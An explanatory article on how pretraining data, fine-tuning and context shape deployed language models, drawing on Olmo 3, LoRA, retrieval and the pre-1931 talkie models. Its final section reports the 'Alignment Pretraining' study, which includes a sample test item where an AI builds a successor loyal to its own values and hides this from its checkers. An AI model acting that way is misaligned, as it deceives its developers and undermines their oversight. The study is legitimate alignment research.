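# Pretraining data, fine-tuning data and prompts: how each shapes a deployed language model

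## What pretraining data, fine-tuning data and prompts each do to a model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write an answer, the program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents all produce text this way. The model calculates the probabilities using billions of stored numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, but they normally stay fixed after a company deploys the model, so every user's question runs through the same numbers.

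A deployed answer therefore depends on two things. One is the weights. The other is the context, meaning all the text the model receives for that answer: the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, the conversation so far, and any examples or documents that somebody has added. In symbols, the answer y is a random sample

y ~ p(y | c; θ)

where c is the context and θ the weights. Training data can affect the answer only through θ. The model does not look anything up in its training corpus when it answers, although it can reproduce passages that training has fixed in the weights. Prompts and documents can affect the answer only through c. Everyday speech blurs this. People often say that they have "trained" a chatbot on their files when they have only put the files in its context.

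### How text changes the weights

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The training program runs the model over a stretch of existing text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty for the whole stretch is the next-token loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

If the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.1 to the loss. If it gave 0.01, the position adds 4.6. The program then takes a gradient step:

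θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

For each weight, the program computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the move. Practical optimisers also rescale each move using recent gradients. After the step, the model gives somewhat more probability to the token that actually came next in that context, and less to the alternatives.

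This formula does not separate knowledge from style, or true sentences from false ones. A training step on an encyclopaedia article makes both its facts and its tone more probable. Any division between a model's general capability and the way it responds has to come from the choice of training text.

Continued pretraining trains a model on more raw documents, such as a company's manuals or text in a new language, using the same loss as pretraining. It can involve a large amount of data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training an existing open model with 8 billion weights on roughly 4 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio.

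Fine-tuning usually means further training on a much smaller set of worked examples, each a question with a model answer. Here the loss usually counts only the answer's tokens:

L(θ) = −Σ_(t in the answer) log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The question still comes before the answer, so it affects every prediction, but the model isn't trained to write questions. The weight update works as before. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that fine-tuning shares pretraining's basic dynamics and differs in the amount of data. They compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with fine-tuned versions at sizes from 1 to 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning had changed the weights most in the last layers, which carry out the final steps of the calculation. In the largest model, a measure of similarity between the two versions' internal states stayed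 above 0.98 through most of the layers and dropped to about 0.94 at the end.

Training on ratings or rewards uses judgements of whole answers, which the next-token loss does not. Preference training makes a better answer more probable relative to a worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

### The stages, with the sizes for one model

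Most developers publish little about their training data. An exception is the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, whose paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion weights. Newer open models follow much the same order. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists pretraining, midtraining, an extension to longer texts, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is well short of the strongest commercial systems, so its figures are a better guide to proportions than to the scale of those systems.

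Pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens. The raw material included 252.6 billion web documents, which the developers cut to 9.7 billion by filtering for spam, length, repetition and language and then removing duplicates. This was still too much for people to read, so one classifier sorted the web text into 24 topics and another scored its quality. The quality classifier's examples of good text came partly from chatbot conversations and a forum where people explain things simply. The developers discarded the lowest-scoring 40% in each topic and repeated the best text up to seven times. To set the balance between topics, they trained many tiny models, with 30 million weights each, on different mixtures and used the results to estimate which mixture would score best. The mixture they chose was weighted heavily towards science and software. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the gains over their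 previous model in mathematics and code, and a slight loss in general knowledge, to this emphasis.

Midtraining, a short late part of pretraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected text. That is less than 2% of the earlier amount, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The learning rate also falls to zero during this stage, which by itself tends to improve a model, so the before-and-after scores don't show how much of the gain came from the data. Ettinger and colleagues got clearer evidence by comparing two lopsided mixtures of 100 billion tokens each. The model trained without mathematics, code or worked reasoning in the mixture scored 27.5 in mathematics, and the one trained on a mixture built around them scored 60.8. However, the second model did worse on multiple-choice questions outside science and engineering, scoring 69.6 against 78.1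 for the first.

The midtraining text also included about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers, more than the 3.4 billion tokens later used to fine-tune the smaller chat version. A "base model" of this kind has therefore already been trained on many examples of how an assistant responds. Training also reproduces the format of the data. In one test, the instruction data contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and the model began to print those markers in its own output. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 49 to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers, so the developers removed the markers from the data.

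The developer next trained the model on long documents, which extended its usable context from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, and then turned this base model into an assistant, a stage called post-training. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Other models wrote many of the example answers. The Think version's preference training used pairs of answers, with the better answer written by a strong model and the worse one by a very weak model. The contrast between the two mattered more than the quality of the better answer. In a test on a development version, fine-tuning on the better answers alone lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

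The scores after each step give a rough idea of what post-training changes. Between the end of fine-tuning and the final version, the larger Think model's score on a broad exam of factual knowledge rose only from 85.3 to 86.4, while its score on a test of following exact instructions rose from 37.0 to 68.1. Its score on one set of competition mathematics problems also rose, from 66.2 to 78.1, which suggests that post-training improves some abilities as well as behavior.

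Customers and researchers usually take a finished or nearly finished model and fine-tune it on their own examples, and the sets can be tiny. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's answers fit a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Seven experts spent about a year producing some 2,800 examples and 5,400 preference pairs. In blind comparisons, expert judges preferred the model trained with the extra examples in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the preference pairs made no statistically significant difference.

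The last influence is the context, which involves no training.

| Data | Amount in Olmo 3 | Contents | Repetition | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages (76%), scientific PDFs (14%), code (7%), some mathematics and reference works | Best web text up to 7 times | Developer, through filters and classifiers |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, reasoning, instructions, selected web text | About once | Developer, source by source |
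| Long-text stage | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) | Long PDFs (34%), midtraining text (66%) | Repeats some midtraining text | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | About 2.2 million examples: 45 billion tokens (Think) or 3.4 billion (7B Instruct) | Chat, mathematics, code, safety, and a few prompts on the model's own identity | Two passes | Developer, example set by example set |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs (Think) or 259,922 (Instruct) | A better and a worse answer to each prompt | One pass | Developer, with other models as authors and judges |
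| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts (Think) or 171,950 (Instruct) | Tasks that software or another model can score | Several attempts at each prompt | Developer |
| Context | Up to 65,536 tokens | Anything | Supplied afresh for each answer | Deployer and user |

The pretraining corpus holds about 90 million times as many tokens as a full context window. The sets also differ in who can inspect them. Anyone can download Olmo 3's data. As the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the developers of most "open-weight" models release the weights without the training data. *Apertus 1.5* calls fully open models "increasingly rare". Sencar and colleagues note that an organisation adapting somebody else's model often cannot obtain or change the original pretraining data. Such an organisation can read all of its own fine-tuning data and its system prompt,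 but it typically knows very little about the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

### LoRA: training a small addition

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a complete second copy of the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, a typical matrix in the attention part of the network has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. Call it W. LoRA leaves W alone and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

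W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is a full 4,096 by 4,096 table of changes, but training adjusts only the entries of A and B. There are 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 of these, or 0.8% of the number in the original matrix. The number 16 is the rank of the update. Because the rank is low, the changes cannot vary freely from cell to cell and must all be combinations of the same 16 patterns. The model has four such attention matrices in each of 32 layers, so a rank-16 update to all of them has 16.8 million trainable numbers, as many as a single original matrix.

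The customer can merge BA into W permanently, or store it as a small separate file and load it when needed. Removing the file restores the old model exactly. LoRA limits the form of a change and the resources needed to make it, but a small file can still alter behaviour on every subject. Which layers to attach it to is an open question. Zhao and colleagues scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems by applying LoRA only to the middle layers, compared with 28% when they applied it to all layers, as is usual, even though ordinary fine-tuning changes the last layers most.

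### How a model uses text in its context

Even with the weights fixed, the context strongly affects the model's output, because each prediction takes the preceding tokens as input. Attention is the part of the network that carries information from one token to another.

In each layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers by multiplying its current representation by three weight matrices. The lists go by the names query, key and value. Roughly, a token's query describes what would be useful at that position, its key describes what the token offers, and its value is the information that it passes on. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query q with the key kⱼ of each token it can look back to, and turns the matches into shares that add up to one:

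aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of the lists. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its share. Suppose the context contains the sentence "Returns are free for 45 days", and the model has just written "You can send it back within". A good match between the query at "within" and the keys at "45 days" gives the values at "45 days" a large share of the sum, which raises the probability of "45" as the next token. This can work even if the sentence never appeared in the training data, because training gave the model a general ability to find and reuse text in its context. The same ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

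The software stores keys and values in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them all for each new token. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, each token adds a key and a value, each 4,096 numbers long, in each of 32 layers. That makes 262,144 numbers per token, or half a megabyte at the usual precision. Three out of four layers use only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the software can drop older entries for those layers.

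The cache is working memory computed from the context and the weights, and writing to it doesn't change the weights. If the sentence about returns is removed from the context, the next calculation has no keys or values from it. The sentence then has no further effect, unless an answer that repeated it is still in the conversation or the operator saves conversations and later trains on them. A chatbot seems to remember what the user wrote five minutes ago because the software keeps the earlier turns in the context.

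Some newer models combine attention with recurrent layers, including Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced in March 2026. A recurrent layer keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of an entry for each token. Like those entries, the summary is computed from the current context and does not change the weights.

### One returns policy in four places

For example, a shop might accept returns of unopened goods for 45 days, while most of its competitors allow 30. It wants a chatbot, built on a model the size of the smaller Olmo 3, to state its 500-token written policy correctly. The policy text could go in four places.

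**In the pretraining corpus**, the policy page would make up about one token in 12 billion, if it got in at all. Olmo 3's filters strip web boilerplate such as "items in cart", remove long passages that recur elsewhere and discard low-scoring pages. If the page survived and appeared once, it would contribute to one gradient step out of roughly 1.4 million, in a batch with about 4 million tokens of other text. That step would change billions of weights by minute amounts, while thousands of other shops' policies would push them towards predicting 30 days. The model would probably imitate a typical returns policy well but not reliably reproduce this shop's terms. If the shop later changed those terms, there would be no simple way to correct the old number, because the weights don't store it as an entry.

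The shop can also teach the model its returns policy through fine-tuning, by writing 300 questions about returns, each with the right answer. Many gradient steps then reinforce the same fact through different questions. Full fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, while LoRA changes only the added matrices A and B. Both methods make "45" a more probable answer to a question about returns, even when the policy isn't in the context. The model also learns whatever else the examples have in common, such as their length and politeness. If the terms change, the shop needs new examples and another training run.

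Putting the policy in the **system prompt** changes no weights. Its 500 tokens come at the start of every conversation and add about 131 million values to the KV cache, which attention can access each time the model generates a token. An edit to the policy takes effect in the next conversation that starts with the new text. However, the policy takes up room in every conversation, even those about unrelated topics such as delivery times. The weights still matter because training teaches the model to interpret such text sensibly and follow it.

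In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short, the policy sits in an ordinary database outside the model. Nothing in the model or its context reflects the policy until a customer asks a question. A search program then looks for relevant passages, often by converting the question and every passage into lists of numbers and picking the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. It pastes those passages into the context ahead of the question. There they work as they would in a system prompt, filling the cache without changing the weights, but only in the conversations that call for them. The shop can update the database at any time and can store far more text there than would fit in a context window. Only experiments can show which arrangement gives the most accurate answers. Retrieval can also fail if the search misses the policy page, because the model then has to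 rely on its weights for the number and will probably answer 30.

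## A model trained only on text from before 1931

Most language models learn largely from the same web pages, so comparing commercial models reveals little about what the pretraining text contributes. A more direct test is to pretrain two models of the same design on different text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*, training one model on old publications and the other on modern web pages.

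The developers' main model, talkie-1930, has 13 billion weights. Its pretraining corpus held 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text stops, is the end of 1930. They chose that date because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

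The second model, talkie-web, was trained on FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The non-profit talkie, which publishes both models, says they have "identical architecture and training FLOPs", meaning the same design and the same number of arithmetic operations in training. Training takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations, or about 2 × 10²² here, so two models of equal size and equal compute also process about the same amount of text. Both are small by current standards, and Olmo 3's pretraining used about 23 times as many tokens. The weights of both models are public, and other researchers have since run their own experiments on them.

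### Language and knowledge

Levine and colleagues ran standard tests on the twins and on smaller pairs built the same way. The old-text model performed about as well as its web twin on core language understanding and numeracy, but clearly worse on factual knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions were about things that did not exist in 1930, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

The developers suspect that the other half comes from two further differences between the corpora, one of which is scanning errors. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every page had to go through optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts a picture of a page into text. In one scanned copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" came out as "everytliinff". Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-read and human-transcribed versions of the same old texts. With equal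 compute, the machine-read text gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of the human transcription, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based OCR makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text, which would defeat the purpose of the corpus.

The corpora also differ in subject matter, since patents, court judgments and newspapers of any period cover different topics from a web crawl. A fairer twin would have learned from modern books, newspapers and patents with the same rate of scanning errors. Without one, researchers can't attribute the remaining knowledge gap to the age of the text alone. The similar language scores are easier to interpret, because talkie-1930 reached them despite the scanning errors.

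The size and even the direction of the gap also depend on the questions. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, then compared the probability each model gave an authentic answer with those it gave wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie-1930 preferred the right answer 44.0% of the time and its web twin 34.1%. The lead was larger on filling in missing text in a passage (39.5% against 18.2%), but those answers are long enough for their style to affect the result, since a web-trained model can prefer a wrong answer simply because it is in modern prose.

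Prose style also affects scores on ordinary tests. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, rewrote HellaSwag questions in an older setting and style, changing baking cookies, for example, to baking biscuits at the hearth. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while talkie-1930's rose slightly, from 51.2% to 52.3%. Part of talkie's deficit on modern tests may therefore come from unfamiliar wording.

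A prompted commercial model can give better period answers than a model trained only on old text. When Underwood and colleagues let models write their answers freely, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on knowledge and inference, while talkie's chat version scored 22.6%. GPT-6 Astra also matched the style of the requested date more closely. It is a far stronger model in general, so the comparison is weak evidence about the corpora, but it shows how much a prompt can do. Each question came with a short description of the kind of author and the date. When the researchers shuffled these descriptions so that they no longer fitted the questions, the scores of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, dropped by 6 to 14 points.

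### How improbable the future looks

A knowledge cutoff should be visible in the probabilities a model assigns. Levine and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how improbable talkie-1930 found each one:

surprise = −log₂ p(description) / length in bytes

Bits per byte is the next-token loss used in training, converted to bits and divided by the length of the text in bytes. A byte is about one English letter. A model that gave each correct letter a probability of one half would score 1 bit per byte, and a model that predicted the text perfectly would score zero.

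The researchers then averaged the scores by decade. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, where talkie's average surprise was 1.138 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.605 for events after it. Because the difference applies to every byte, it adds 47 bits to a description 100 letters long, which makes the text about a hundred trillion times less probable.

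Luo and colleagues checked whether later events are harder to predict from any description by running a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same events. Its curve stayed nearly flat, so the rise comes from the old training text. The rise is a poor measure of forecasting, though. An event can score badly because nobody in 1930 could have foreseen it, or because its description contains a name or technical term that did not yet exist.

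The curve also depends on how well the developers kept later text out. Modern text can enter an old corpus through a wrong date in a catalogue, or through an introduction or footnote that an editor added decades later. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents whose word sequences looked anachronistic, but the filter missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, one version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, but dated two of them to 1935 instead of 1933. The 13-billion-parameter model also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

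Luo and colleagues found a less obvious way for later text to enter their own corpus, which stops at 1913. Library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so volumes from the 1960s could pass the filter if the journal began before 1913. They traced their model's answer about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to such a volume. The leaks in talkie seem to be small. When Luo and colleagues asked its chat version about 1,025 events from after 1930, it gave correct information about 0.9% of them, and none of those answers also included the right year. Leaked text would make later events less surprising to the model, so a corpus without leaks would probably produce a steeper curve.

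### Other models with early cutoffs

Several groups have trained models only on text from before a cutoff date. Economists want to test forecasting methods on past data, and an ordinary model spoils the test because its training data includes what happened next. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several model families built to avoid this problem, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Historians are more interested in models such as Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion weights and comes in versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

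Luo and colleagues tested their TypewriterLM and four other historical models on HellaSwag and the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on either.

| Model | Weights | Training text ends | HellaSwag | ARC (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 25.9% | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 28.2% | 33.9% |
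| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 36.1% | 43.3% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 49.8% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern text) | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern text) | 4 billion | 2025 | 65.9% | 77.4% |

The historical models with later cutoffs also tend to be larger, so the table can't show how much the extra decades of text helped. It does show how inefficient it is to train on old text. On HellaSwag, talkie-1930 scores only slightly higher than GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many weights.

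In April 2026, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text for later versions. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### Python from examples in the prompt

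A model trained only on old text is especially useful for studying what a model can learn from its context. Python didn't exist before 1931, so if talkie-1930 writes a working Python program, it must have learned the language from the prompt or from later text that leaked into its training data. Levine and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, placing a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and got credit if any attempt worked.

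The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the models trained on web text, which included code. The old-text models' scores did rise with size, but slowly. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

The most interesting success was a function called decode_shift. The prompt supplied the code for its opposite, encode_shift, which disguises a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The central formula is

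`chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))`

Here `ord` turns a letter into its code number, with "a" as 97 and "z" as 122, and `chr` turns a number back into a letter. `%` gives the remainder after division. For the letter "y", number 121, the formula first gives 121 + 5 − 97 = 29. Dividing 29 by 26 leaves 3, and 3 + 97 = 100, the number for "d". Taking the remainder makes the alphabet wrap round from "z" to "a".

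The model had to write the function that recovers the original message. It repeated the line and changed `+ 5` to `- 5`. For "d" this gives 100 − 5 − 97 = −2. In Python, the remainder of −2 divided by 26 is 24, and 24 + 97 = 121, which is "y" again.

Levine and colleagues say that this "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". That is possible, since "encode" and "decode" are opposites in ordinary English and the model replaced an addition with the matching subtraction. But the prompt contained all but one character of the answer, and the model had 100 attempts, so it could also have produced the minus sign by copying the example with small random changes. The result is better evidence for the more modest claim that general skill with text, learned from books and newspapers, is enough for a model to copy and adapt a notation absent from its training data.

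### From base model to chatbot

The base version of talkie-1930 only continues text. To turn it into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues needed example questions and answers, but the usual datasets would have introduced modern facts and a modern idea of how an assistant should sound. They therefore took their first examples from old reference works with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries and encyclopaedias.

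Fine-tuning on these was not enough to make the model follow instructions well, so the developers added two more rounds of training, both using modern models. In the first, which was preference training, talkie answered a range of new prompts and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. Claude's average rating of talkie's answers to prompts kept out of training rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the second, the developers fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations it had with another Claude model.

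Training on the judge's preferences led an earlier version with 7 billion weights to answer in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites, even though its pretraining corpus was almost entirely free of modern text. Preference training can teach a format that the pretraining text rarely contained. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, considers the base model a rare example of a model trained entirely on out-of-copyright text, but excludes the chat version because Claude was used in its training.

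Willison also gave the chat version his usual test, asking it to draw a pelican on a bicycle in SVG, a modern image format. The reply began, "An SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle was generated in 1860." Post-training had made the model respond to requests, but nothing in its training had taught it what an SVG was. It made up a plausible answer in the style of an old reference book.

Post-training also seemed to make the model more knowledgeable about its own period. Luo and colleagues asked about 719 events from before the cutoff and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate information beyond the question. The base model answered 2.9% correctly and the chat version 34.5%. Some of those facts could have come from the encyclopaedias or the conversations with Claude, but most of the gain probably comes from learning how to answer questions. In the test by Underwood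 and colleagues, which compares probabilities and doesn't require the model to write anything, post-training lowered the score on knowledge and inference from 44.0% to 25.1%.

For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues avoided a modern judge by accepting an example answer only if its words appeared in a source passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". This kept modern vocabulary out of the answers, although Claude still helped write the questions. The resulting model followed instructions about as well as talkie's chat version on most measures, but recalled far fewer events.

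Fine-tuning can also make a modern model write in the style of an earlier period. When Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for their historical questions, its score for sounding like authentic period writing rose from 11.9 to 88.4 out of 100, but its score for filling gaps in passages fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

### Fine-tuning both twins to repair software

A few examples in a prompt taught talkie-1930 very little programming, but a much larger fine-tuning set had more effect. In *talkie-1930-coder*, Ricardo Olmedo (ricdomolm) fine-tuned the base model and its web twin on 100,000 records of software repair. Olmedo is a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and was not one of talkie's developers.

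Each record, or trajectory, follows an AI system through one repair. The system reads files, runs commands, looks at the output and edits the code. As in most fine-tuning, the loss included only the tokens the system wrote, here its commands and edits, not what the computer printed.

The test was a 446-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. The old-text model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 problems in five runs, an average of 20, or 4.48%. The web twin solved an average of about 26 problems, or 5.75%, over three runs.

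Talkie-1930 was pretrained on text from before computers existed, while its twin was pretrained on web pages that included code. If fine-tuning could only bring out programming skills already in the weights, talkie-1930 should have solved almost no problems, if any. It solved nearly four-fifths as many as its twin, so the repair records must have supplied most of what it used, including Python and how to find and fix a fault. Pretraining still contributed the ability to read English problem reports and to learn complicated patterns from text. The result counts against a strong form of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model presents what it learned in pretraining.

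The numbers are too small to show how much the web pretraining helped. The gap of 1.27 percentage points is slightly less than twice its standard error, so with three runs for one model and five for the other, it could be chance. Those runs also repeat the test on a single trained copy of each model, and training new copies on the same data might have moved the scores further. Even if the gap is real, scanning errors in the old corpus could account for it as easily as the absence of code. The twenty or so problems that talkie-1930 solved may also have been among the easiest, needing only a small edit of a familiar kind.

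The fine-tuning set was also unusually large. The project on Islamic ethics described earlier used about 2,800 examples, each probably much shorter than a record of a whole repair. Teaching a skill from scratch with 100,000 long records is closer to a small second round of pretraining than to the fine-tuning most organisations do. The experiment does not show how talkie-1930 would have performed with a few thousand records.

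Both twins are also weak programmers compared with other small models. Olmedo (2025), in *mini-coder*, trained two modern models on 400,000 repair records, four times as many as the twins had. The 1.7-billion-weight model solved 18.6% of SWE-bench Verified and the 4-billion-weight model solved 26.8%, several times the twins' scores at a fraction of their size. Both models had also received much more extensive modern pretraining. The near-tie between the twins may therefore mean only that 260 billion tokens of general web text prepare a model poorly for programming. It doesn't show how large the advantage would be for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, including plenty of code.

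## Stories about AI in the pretraining data, and whether later training removes their effect

Pretraining text affects a model's knowledge and style, as the models trained on old publications show, and it may also affect conduct. A web crawl contains science fiction about murderous computers, news about chatbots, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. An assistant's system prompt often describes the model as an AI, and the model then produces text that could plausibly come from one. If the AIs in its training text mostly lie and seize power, its answers may also tend toward deception and power-seeking. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of its developers and users.

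Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch on corpora that differed in their content about AI. They then gave all the models the same post-training to see how much of the difference remained.

### Four corpora

Each model has 6.9 billion weights. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to train the models on the format of the later test.

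The unfiltered baseline model was trained on this text unchanged. For the filtered model, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove documents about AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "RLHF", were enough to exclude a document, while others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, and the researchers replaced them by repeating text that had passed. They wanted to miss as little as possible, so the filter also removed a lot of harmless text. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers, so this included ordinary writing about software and science.

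The other two models were trained on all the unfiltered text plus extra documents about AI, equal to about 1% of the total (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). One model's extra documents described AIs taking harmful actions in high-stakes situations, while the other's described AIs behaving well in the same situations, often after considering the harmful option. Language models wrote all of these documents, many of which are "stories" only in a loose sense, since they include research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film plots.

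### The test and the base-model results

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from published texts about AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from the people who check it. The prompt told the model that it was an AI and asked for a single letter. The researchers asked every question in eight versions, using four layouts and both orders of the answers.

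Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. These held-out questions test whether an effect extends to situations that the added text doesn't cover.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for the post-trained models with a system prompt that described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

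| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (unfiltered) | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Most of it removed (filtered) | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
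| Misaligned AIs added after midtraining | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Aligned AIs added after midtraining | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the largest effect of the four main conditions, cutting misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions. Filtering helped much less. This makes sense if a model needs examples of how an AI should act, because the filter left very few examples of any kind.

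A model that picked letters at random would score 50%, as would one that always picked the first answer, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The unfiltered baseline model, which favoured one position more than any other model in the group, scored 45%. That is close to what guessing would produce, as is the 51% scored by the model trained on added text about misaligned AIs, so neither score is evidence of a preference for bad behaviour.

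The harmful documents made no difference on the held-out questions, where the rate of misaligned answers stayed at 40%. Tice and colleagues have no settled explanation. Ordinary web text already includes a lot about dangerous AI, so another 1% might have added little, but this can't be the whole reason. Adding 500 million tokens of the same material only in midtraining raised the held-out rate to 60%, and adding them afterwards raised it to 68%. The model trained on harmful documents throughout got the same midtraining mix as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion tokens earlier, yet it chose the misaligned answer less often. Its rate fell sharply early in midtraining, even though a steady share of the text still showed AIs behaving badly.

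### After identical post-training

Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned every model and gave it preference training, using the data for Olmo 3's Instruct version. With the helpful-assistant prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with added text about aligned AIs. Without a system prompt, the figures were 35% and 13%. The added text made up about 1% of the pretraining data, and it still had an effect after a post-training stage of ordinary size for a small model.

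Oddly, after post-training, the model given text about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining did better than the baseline, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Other researchers have similarly found that some toxic text in pretraining can lead to a safer final model. The explanation would have to depend on timing, since the models that received such text late remained worse than the baseline after post-training, at 42% and 43%. The researchers could also afford only one run of each condition, at about $35,000 a model, so chance could have produced the result.

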